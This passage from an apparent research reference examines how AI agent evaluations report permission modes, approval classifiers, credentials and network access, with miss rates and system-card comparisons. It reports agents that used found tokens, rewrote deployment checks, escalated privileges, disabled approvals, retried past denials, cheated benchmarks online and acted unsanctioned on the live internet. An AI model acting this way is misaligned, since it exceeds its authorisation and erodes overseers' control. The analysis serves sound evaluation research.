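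After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules had a block rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan assigned some later participants directly to the group with rules. All three designs would fit the description "with human oversight".

### Why published miss rates differ

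The classifier's rates vary even more. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, gives miss rates for two sets of dangerous actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same product with 128 prompts for routine software operations. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which targets the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was.

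A miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that an approver lets through. The last column applies each published rate to the 40 attempts in the example.

| Tester | Test cases | Missed | Harmful outcomes from 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | 2 |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after changes to the classifier | 7% | 3 |
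| Anthropic | 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command | 11% | 4 |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 7 |
| Ji and colleagues | Dangerous actions among the 160 the classifier judged | 70.3% | 28 |
| Ji and colleagues | Dangerous actions among all 253 that changed something | 81.0% | 32 |

By these figures, "auto mode approved the actions" could mean anywhere from 2 to 32 harmful outcomes. At 32, the classifier would have done little better than the testers in the August study.

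Differences in the test cases probably explain most of the spread. The August study used plainly dangerous commands, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests whose limits were unclear. They attribute the gap between their rate and Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and say the results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's account of its own misses also supports this explanation. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

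The 70.3% covers only actions that reached the classifier, so it measures the classifier's judgement, while the 81.0% covers every action that changed something and so measures what the whole product let through. Anthropic's 17% is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier's two stages let through, so it is more comparable to the 70.3% than to the 81.0%.

Anthropic's 52 real actions are a narrow sample. They come from its own staff's sessions, where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. The 17% miss rate represents nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

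The classifier can also affect results by blocking harmless actions, because an agent that cannot take them may fail its task. Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its staff. Ji and colleagues put the figure at 31.9% for the actions that the classifier judged in the independent test. Tests that use ambiguous requests would probably produce rates closer to theirs, and agents are most likely to overstep on such requests.

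The classifier also changed over this period. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the engineering post and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. After Ji and colleagues published in April 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier in a two-week pilot, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A reader therefore needs to know which version of the classifier was tested, and on what kind of case, before applying any of these rates to another study.

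### Experiments that change the approver

Few studies from 2026 vary the approval step while holding the model fixed, and fewer vary credentials. Research on unrequested actions by coding agents is new. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only one paper in its category for measuring such actions.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct experiment. It used one agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and varied the approver. The team tested 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that can lead to harm, and 102 harder tasks that they built. Their approver, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and judges its effects before committing them.

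| Approval step | Harmful outcome, SABER | Completed safely, SABER | Harmful outcome, harder tasks | Completed safely, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| Caper in the benchmark harness | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

Two comparisons in the table keep the harness constant. In the benchmark harness, adding Caper cut harmful outcomes on SABER from 19.7% to 6.7%. Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut them from 14.8% to 10.0%. The difference between no approval and auto mode is harder to interpret because the harness also changed. Wu and colleagues also ran the auto mode classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results in its row are not for the product Anthropic ships.

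The approver also changed how much work the agent finished. On SABER, adding Caper in the benchmark harness lowered safe completion by almost nine points. On the harder tasks, it raised safe completion from 17.6% to 60.8%, partly because the agent received a reason for each refusal and could look for another way to do the task. An approver can therefore raise or lower an agent's capability score.

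Approval settings can change results more than the choice of model does. In tests by Wu and colleagues with no approval step, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the SABER tasks, 33 points more than GLM-5.3-Flash. Adding Caper to GLM-5.3-Flash changed its result by 13 points. On the harder tasks, Caper had the larger effect: results with and without it differed by 64 points, while the two models differed by 20. A table that attributed such differences to the model alone could be badly wrong. However, Wu and colleagues designed Caper and one of the two test sets, and ran each task only once, so another group would need to confirm the size of the effect.

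Anthropic commissioned a second comparison from a testing company, Trajectory Labs, which planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The test used 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex followed the malicious instructions in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automated review. Anthropic's latest models followed them in 0.09% of attempts on average with permission checks bypassed, and in none in auto mode.

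Moving to automated review lowered the rate by 13 points for one model and by less than a tenth of a point for the others, which had almost no harmful attempts left to block. This is consistent with the formula. Full access in Codex also removes the sandbox, so automated review may not explain all of the 13-point drop. Anthropic had an interest in the ranking, but that matters less when comparing one competitor's model with itself under two settings.

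*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared entire coding-agent products running the same model. The study gave four agents benign requests in 500 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the authorised scope. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands, 5.4% in Codex, 10.4% in Gemini CLI and 27.7% in Claude Code.

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its asking before it continues, while the other three products ran with permissive settings. Approvals may well explain part of the gap, but the prompts, tools and control loop also differed. Rates among the three permissive products ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%, so something other than approval style must matter. The result supports reporting the whole harness more than it supports singling out approvals.

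The wording of the request can also change the attempt rate. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of what the agent had permission to do, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overstepped in 15.8% of 76 hand-picked scenarios, compared with 3.9% when the statement was included. The effect was smaller in their larger set, where they varied several other features at the same time. For a different model, GLM-4.6, the increase was 17.1 percentage points in the hand-picked scenarios but 2.6 in the larger set.

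The approval setting can also make little visible difference when agents rarely attempt harmful actions. In Dhuri's test, agents ran with their permission prompts off, and in some runs a separate gate blocked forbidden requests. The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, and the gate stopped all five. Without the gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Because of an error in Dhuri's run script, the gated and ungated runs mostly had different instruction files, so comparing the two rates does not isolate the gate's effect. The rates do suggest that a study would have to be large to measure the effect of approvals, because at about six attempts per hundred steps, even a perfect approver would prevent only about six harmful outcomes.

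### Credentials and privileges

Credentials limit which actions can take effect, regardless of who approves them. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential that nobody gave it. It can still do harm with the credentials it has. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested several agents working side by side. Strict enforcement stopped them from acting outside their assigned scope, but an agent could still misreport the severity of its own incident, which it was allowed to report on, and this occasionally hindered another agent.

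Few assessments directly measure how much permission and approval settings change results. *CreepScope* (2026) compares permissions that last with permissions that expire after use. Under lasting permissions, one model carried out a planted action it no longer had any reason to take. With expiring permissions, the software denied the action and the model recovered. *CreepScope* presents this as a single case of containment and makes no broader claim.

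Credentials may also affect what the agent attempts, because it can only try to use an account it can find. Dhuri left an access token in some test repositories. One agent used the token successfully in all five runs without an instruction file and in none of the five runs with the file. Five runs are too few to establish that the file had an effect, but they show that a token left in a repository can affect a test's result.

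The evidence on how access affects task success is much better. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 pairs of model and harness on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each pair attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the most open level, the agent had an administrator's account, an open network and a writable filesystem. The middle level removed only the administrator's account. The strictest level also limited the network to an approved list, made most of the filesystem read-only and locked down the remaining privileges.

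Every pair did worse at the strictest level than at the most open one. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. Davidovich and colleagues give results at all three levels for two models in their developers' own harnesses:

| Model and harness | Administrator, open network | Ordinary account, open network | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
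| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points, 15.3 of them from losing the administrator's account. Grok 4.5 scored slightly higher at the strictest level than with an ordinary account, but with three attempts per task the difference may be noise. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Luna grew from 10 points at the open level to 21 at the strictest, so the measured lead on the same tasks depends heavily on the permission settings.

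Part of the 18-point drop was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks have no solution that the strictest level permits. Scoring errors also slightly exaggerated the drop. Neither problem comes close to explaining all of it, so even an evaluator who only wants a capability score has good reason to state the agent's privileges.

### Network access

An agent with open network access can score higher by finding the answer instead of working it out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, reviewed its own agent evaluation logs in late 2025 to see how often this had happened. A language model searched the logs, and people checked the cases of successful cheating it found.

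On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install packages. OpenAI's o3 looked up the published fix in two of the 498 tasks. CAISI found no such case for the other four models. If o3 would have failed both tasks without looking up the fix, internet access added 0.4 percentage points to its score.

On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task using a solution it found online, and one in which o3 did. The number of attempts per task varied between models, so these counts do not translate directly into scores. With one attempt per task, three cases would account for 7.5 percentage points of a model's score.

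These counts come from older logs of 2025 models that CAISI had collected for other purposes, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. On Cybench, only newer, more capable models succeeded by looking up answers, which suggests that current agents could do so more often. After OpenAI's July incident, readers also cannot assume that a stated network restriction held.

No experiment published in 2026 appears to vary network access alone. The closest, by Davidovich and colleagues, changes the network, filesystem and privileges together at its strictest level. It also measures how much agents lose when they cannot reach useful sites, but not how much they gain by copying answers. Switching off the network could lower a score by blocking useful sites or by preventing copying. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks with and without the network and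 then check the logs for lookups.

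## What developers' system cards state

In recent system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic often make clear whether the product's safeguards were on. They seldom name the permission mode, the approver or the agent's accounts, and when they do, they omit details a reader would need to recreate the setup.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on three later dates that month. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarizes the main results from its system cards, including those for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026 for high-volume work such as browser use.

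### Fourteen tests and their configurations

The table covers tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in content the agent reads), harmful requests from users, computer use, and actions nobody requested. The grades are this reference's own interpretation, based on the rule in the first section. "Off" means the developer explicitly reports running the test without the product's safeguards.

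The OpenAI rows cover sections 4 to 8 of the Astra card. The grades in the Anthropic rows are for the summaries on the Transparency Hub. The full cards describe the tests in more depth and might get better grades. The table doesn't include Google, Meta or xAI, so it can't support conclusions about their cards.

| Test | Card and section | Permission mode | Approval policy | Credentials | Environment | Safeguards |
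|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests to agents | Astra, 4.1.3 | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prompt injection, internal test | Astra, 5.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reaction to a denied action | Astra, 8.2.1 | Partly | Partly | Not stated | Partly | Stated (off) |
| Reaction to warnings | Astra, 8.2.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Stated (off) |
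| Planted target in hacking tasks | Astra, 8.2.3 | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Stated (off) |
| Computer use at work | Astra, 8.4 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not stated |
| Messages from other agents | Astra, 8.5.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Not stated |
| Simulated Codex sessions | Astra, 8.6 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Not stated |
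| Malicious coding requests | Haiku 5.5, 5.1.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated (off) |
| Harmful computer tasks | Haiku 5.5, 5.1.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Stated (off) |
| Prompt injection, shared benchmark | Haiku 5.5, 5.2.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated (off) |
| Prompt injection, trained attacker | Haiku 5.5, 5.2.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated (off) |
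| Prompt injection in computer use | Fable 5.1, no number given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated (off), partly (on) |
| Sandbox escape | Opus 5.5, no number given | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Not stated |

Safeguards are the only item rated "stated" for any of the fourteen tests. For eight of them, the developer reports at least one result obtained without the product's safeguards. In one sentence, Anthropic states that a whole group of tests measures the model without the extra safeguards in its products unless noted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 does the same for its agent tests in Claude Code and computer use. A similar sentence could state the permission mode or the credentials for a group of tests with almost no extra effort.

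OpenAI ran the tests in section 8.2 of the card without its "system-level safeguard stack", but readers cannot tell whether that stack included its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that this monitoring covers all tool-using work with Astra, including evaluations, and alerts people who can stop a run.

For the other parts, developers mostly describe the setting the test was designed to examine. In section 8.2.1, OpenAI studied how an agent reacts when Auto-review has just denied an action. Auto-review is a Codex feature in which a second model judges certain commands. The denial message included an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. The agent could stop, look for a safer route, retry, or exploit a poor configuration to get past the reviewer.

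At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying, and exploited the poor configuration in 0.3%. Astra did neither. OpenAI explains the approval step because readers could not understand these results without knowing about it. But it doesn't give the reviewer's instructions, the flaw in the configuration or the agent's accounts, so another tester could not rebuild the test.

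Section 8.2.3 similarly reports a test without stating user privileges. OpenAI took very difficult tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which agents must capture a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort, while Astra mounted none. The card mentions user privileges only in section 8.7, in an excerpt from a monitoring model's instructions. According to the excerpt, an agent could escalate from an ordinary user to an administrator on one of the planted services.

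Section 8.5.2 describes network access most clearly. The agent had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board stored in a local browser cache. The board contained instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. Again, OpenAI would have had difficulty explaining the test without describing the board.

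In Anthropic's sandbox-escape test for Opus 5.5, the configuration varies between scenarios. A Claude model acting as an investigator builds the scenarios to tempt the tested model to cross a boundary on its own initiative. Opus 5.5 tried to do so in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts low in severity because the model only read data across a weak boundary, went no further when it met a stronger one, and reported what it had done. Readers can't tell which configurations the 1.5% reflects unless Anthropic publishes the scenarios, or at least how often each kind of boundary and account appeared.

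The missing permission mode may matter less for malicious coding requests. Section 5.1.1 of the Haiku 5.5 card describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model, working in Claude Code, 61 requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each ten times. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful requests, and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%.

The permission mode would hardly affect these figures if the graders judged only the model's replies. If they looked for finished malware, an unattended run in Manual mode could make a willing model appear to refuse, because Claude Code would deny most of its file edits. However, Haiku 5.5 assisted with 98.9% of the permitted requests, so the harness probably did not block much.

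### Results with and without a confirmation policy

In section 8.4, OpenAI comes closest to reporting an approval setting alongside a score. It placed agents in realistic workplace applications for messaging, email, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, complex permissions and some easily confused resources, but every task could be completed safely.

OpenAI's instructions to its deployed agents include a confirmation policy, which specifies when to pause for the user's approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. OpenAI ran the tests with and without this policy, and labels the version with the policy as the default for users. The table gives the share of misaligned outcomes overall and for two of the seven categories.

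| Outcome | Confirmation policy | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes | Without | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes | With | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | Without | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions | With | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | Without | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
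| Data exfiltration | With | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |

The policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by 10.8 points and Astra's by 0.4, which reduced Astra's lead over Sol from 15.4 points to 5.0. A customer who uses the default policy should therefore expect Astra to improve on Sol by about a third as much as it does without the policy.

Under the same settings, Luna's and Sol's rates are within a point of each other, and which model does better depends on the setting. But if one report gave Luna's rate with the policy (7.2%) and another gave Sol's without it (18.8%), and neither mentioned the policy, Luna would appear far safer.

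The policy also worked better against some harms than others. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell by about four fifths, while its rate of data leaks fell by a little over a third. A possible explanation is that a purchase is an obvious moment to ask the user, while an agent pasting private data into a message may not recognise that this needs approval.

OpenAI does not say who played the user when the agent asked for approval. In the formula from the previous section, the policy could have lowered the attempt rate, because the model reconsidered before acting. It could also have lowered the share of attempts that were approved, because a simulated user refused some requests. Only the first effect would remain for a customer who approves everything.

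The published table has no completion rates. An agent that stopped to ask and never received an answer would count as safe even though it had not done the work. The number of tasks is also missing, so readers can't tell whether the rise in Astra's data exfiltration from 4.3% to 4.5% is more than noise. The policy consists of instructions that the model can disregard. A permission mode that the harness enforces might give different results even with the same rules.

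Anthropic reports prompt injection results for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without additional safeguards. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 prompt injection attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Without the additional safeguards, 2 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), and the rate was the same with them.

Readers can infer that the model accounted for nearly all of the resistance to attacks in this test. Only two attacks succeeded without the safeguards, which is too few to conclude that the safeguards are useless. The older Fable 5, with an attack success rate of 2.50%, would have been a better model for measuring their effect. Anthropic also does not list the safeguards it switched on, so another tester could reproduce only the condition without them.

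### A score without a configuration

In section 5.2 of the Astra card, OpenAI reports its own prompt injection test. An automated attacker, GPT-Red, generates malicious instructions and places them in third-party content to divert the agent from the user's request. The share of attacks the model resisted, averaged over the queries the defending model receives, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card, which introduced the test.

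Astra resists these attacks much better than the comparison model, judging by the failure rate, which fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly eighteenfold. OpenAI probably used the same settings for both models, though it does not say so. If so, the direction of the change does not depend on what those settings were.

The remaining 0.21% is much harder to interpret. A failure could mean that the model said it would follow the hidden instruction, that it issued a tool call, or that the call took effect. If there was an approval step, an attack that persuaded the model but was blocked at that step might count as a successful defence. The section doesn't indicate whether the agent could reach email, files or payments, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were on.

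An approval setting could plausibly change such a score by more than the reported improvement. In the Trajectory Labs test, the gap between full access and automated review in Codex was 13 points, while the improvement in section 5.2 is 3.6 points. The two tests used different attacks, so this comparison does not show that approvals affected OpenAI's score, but readers cannot rule it out.

A failure rate per query is also of little use for judging the risk in a long session unless the reader knows how many hostile pages or messages the agent will meet. If every query carried an attack and each attack independently had a 0.21% chance of success, about 19% of 100-query sessions would include at least one successful attack. At 3.77%, about 98% would. These figures are only illustrative, because real attacks aren't independent and most content is harmless.

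Missing settings are a bigger problem when readers compare developers. Anthropic reports that an attacker has a 7.1% chance of succeeding against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US government institutes. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark, also across 15 attempts per scenario. From these figures, the models look about equally robust.

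Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 without its extra protections, while OpenAI describes the tested version of Astra as a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". The phrase is unclear because a checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and safeguards are usually separate from the model. If external filters were running, Astra had protection during testing that Haiku 5.5 did not. The attacks may also have differed.

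The mix of tasks could shift the average even further. Haiku 5.5's rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% for operating a computer through its screen, so a benchmark with more screen-based tasks would make the same model look much weaker.

### Settings in incident narratives

Developers disclose more about access when they describe individual cases than when they report scores. Section 8.6 of the Astra card includes both kinds of disclosure. OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn from each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each generate a new one in the production Codex harness. Another model simulated the tool results and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.

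A monitor graded each turn for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73.

This comparison is fairly reliable even without a full description of the configuration, because both models continued the same conversations in the same harness. The 0.063% figure does not apply to other users. OpenAI doesn't give the permission modes or accounts used in the original sessions, and it warns that the results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

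OpenAI then describes four flagged cases:

- While investigating duplicate notifications, Astra found a service's secret bot token in its settings and used it to read Slack messages.
- During an emergency deployment, it rewrote a script that allowed only the main code branch to reach production, and then tried to deploy from another branch.
- After the normal route had refused to add test users to a workspace, it used an escalated administrative connection to create the memberships directly in the database.
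- When a user requested an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, it enabled every available action across the helper's chat, source-control and task-system connections, and switched off approval for each action.

These descriptions identify the credential, the access it gave, and the approval setting that Astra changed, but none of that information appears beside the score. Even in these descriptions, OpenAI does not give the permission mode Astra itself was working in, so readers cannot tell whether anyone would have had to approve the command that read the token.

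Credentials deserve more attention in this test than they receive. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although the overall rate of flags fell. Both models started from the same sessions, so differences in the credentials available at the start do not explain the gap. The overall rate still depends on how many credentials there were to find, and a company that keeps tokens out of its developers' workspaces might see far fewer such cases.

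Anthropic has named a permission mode when explaining incidents, but its Transparency Hub names none beside the Claude Code score for Haiku 5.5. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described Claude models that reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three organisations. In a later assessment of such incidents, Anthropic listed the safeguards in Claude Code's auto mode among the defences the incidents had lacked.

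Explaining an incident means accounting for why nothing stopped the agent, which naturally leads to permissions and approvals, whereas a table of scores doesn't require that explanation. The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from one card and one set of incident reports, and only Anthropic names the mode.

The Claude Code score is also harder to interpret because Anthropic calls the defences in auto mode safeguards, whereas the auto mode classifier is an approver in this reference's terms. If "without the extra safeguards" means without that classifier, the coding test did not run in auto mode, but it could have run in any of five other modes.

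Some of the detail now appears outside the cards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish reports on model behaviour more often than cards come out. It covers cases such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website or using URL shorteners to get around a fetch tool's limits. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and gave less detail on each case to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. That is a good reason to omit a website's name, but it would rarely justify omitting the agent's permission mode.

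Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on sandboxing in training and evaluations, and on blocking classifiers in internal use. Such descriptions can help readers understand how the company works in general, but reports should also state which sandbox was used for each score.

### Older cards and agent products

The newest cards include direct tests of approvals. One is the new Auto-review test in the Astra card, which OpenAI built after the model had finished training. Tests of agents in general are older, as Anthropic had listed agentic safety among the main groups of safety tests in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 a year earlier.

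Older results are difficult to use as a baseline. OpenAI dropped two prompt injection tests that appeared in past cards, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. Readers could partly infer the agent's tools from those names, whereas the replacement is named after the attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI still uses one set of tests from the card for ChatGPT agent, a product it launched in 2025, but those tests cover harmful requests that combine text and images, not approvals.

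Developers also correct their cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 originally gave wrong numbers for a Claude Code test. Anthropic published the right ones in a different document that August and amended the card in September. OpenAI similarly noted on 22 September that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations in the Astra card and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who quotes a score from a card should therefore also give the version's date.

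System cards cover only part of the market for agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 agent products using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers. Only four had their own system card, and 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The Index does not record whether the disclosed results included the test configuration. Its figures predate all the cards in the table above.

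Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, found shortcomings in Anthropic's documentation and similar ones in the OpenAI and Google cards it examined. Simula also judged that Anthropic disclosed more than the others about test contamination and comparisons with competitors. The review covers transparency and reproducibility in general, so it is only indirect evidence about permissions and approvals.

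### The reply that a card describes a model

Developers present many of these results as properties of a model that customers will use in many products. Anthropic says its agentic safety tests measure the model on its own. OpenAI says the tests in section 8.2 are meant to check baseline behaviour, before it adds safeguards in deployment.

Testing a model without its safeguards can be sensible. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model released under two names with different safeguards, and Anthropic applies one result to both where the safeguards play no part in a test. Testing without filters also keeps readers from mistaking a better filter for a better model. No developer could describe every configuration its customers will choose, and most do not exist when the card comes out.

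Every agent test involves a harness. Anthropic's malicious coding test ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's simulation used the production Codex harness with its system prompt, so product settings were part of both tests, whether or not the cards mention them. Qu and colleagues found that the same model can overstep far more often in one product than in another.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic says that teams of experts working with the model reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular product surfaces and tools, and not necessarily to the model's capability. Similar problems could also affect automated tests.

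The reply therefore justifies omitting the settings of future products, but not the settings of the test that produced the score. Developers can also extend a model's card when a product needs its own description, as OpenAI did in late September when it added an appendix to the Astra card for dots, its always-on agents built on Astra. For the malicious coding test of Haiku 5.5, the missing facts would fit in a sentence or two: the version of Claude Code, its permission mode and rules, how the run started, which accounts the agent could use, and where its commands took effect.

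## What third-party evaluators' reports state

Independent evaluators usually describe, at least in outline, where an agent ran. They rarely mention whether any of its actions needed approval, and most do not list the accounts it started with. Like the developers' system cards, their reports give the most detail about safeguards, mainly because UK AISI reports when it has switched them off.

### Seven assessments compared

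Three of the assessments in the table are by UK AISI. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine cyber evaluation took action against real people and organisations in July 2026. UK AISI later placed GPT-6 Astra and two older OpenAI models in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked targets outside their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covered Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models had to break into.

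Other bodies ran the remaining four assessments. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* covers attacks that use hostile instructions in emails or files to take over an agent. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) is a joint study by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes.

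| Assessment | Part graded | Permission mode | Approval policy | Credentials | Environment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, live-internet incident | Whole post | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Stated (cyber classifiers off) |
| UK AISI, Astra simulation | Account by Help Net Security | Not stated | Partly | Not stated | Partly | Stated (cyber classifiers off) |
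| UK AISI, Zero Energy | Account by Help Net Security | Not stated | Not stated | Stated (none) | Partly | Stated (off) |
| CAISI, agent hijacking | Whole post | Not stated | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Not stated |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Summary, list of access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly |
| Seah and colleagues, leakage and fraud | Scope, pp. 4–13 | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not stated |
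| Baek and colleagues, data leakage | Section V, pp. 3–5 | Not stated | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not stated |

The grades apply only to the parts listed. UK AISI's full reports on Astra and Zero Energy might earn higher grades than the press accounts did, and METR's full post might earn a higher grade than its list of access did. The joint exercise's cybersecurity strand, which starts on page 31, is not graded. The table does not include Apollo Research, so it is not evidence about that company's own reports.

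No assessment gets credit for reporting the permission mode. A likely reason is that institutes often write their own harnesses, which lack named modes like those in Claude Code or Codex, so evaluators may think they have nothing to report. But the sentence "every tool call ran without approval" would be enough for a "stated" grade, and readers would no longer have to infer this from the lack of any mention of approvals.

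### The live-internet incident

UK AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It did 122 runs across seven models, in virtual machines that isolated the agents from its other systems. It gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' underlying capability.

Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The counts by model follow, with the number of affected Mythos 5 runs calculated by subtraction.

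| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned live actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained line of activity. One agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used. Testers can rebuild a virtual machine between runs but cannot reset the public internet, so the nine runs were not independent.

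The *Incident Report* describes no step in which anyone on the testing side approved the agent's actions. UK AISI credits human review with limiting the damage, but the reviewer was a maintainer of an outside software project who refused the agent's malicious code. UK AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm only after the agent had acted. The institute has since promised monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.

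The report also doesn't list the accounts the agents started with. That list would have been less useful than usual, because the agents were on an open network and created their own accounts. A tester who reports "no credentials" should therefore also report whether the agent could reach sites where it could sign up.

According to UK AISI, nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. Both accounts can be true, but each alone gives a different impression of how clearly the agents had been warned. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope.

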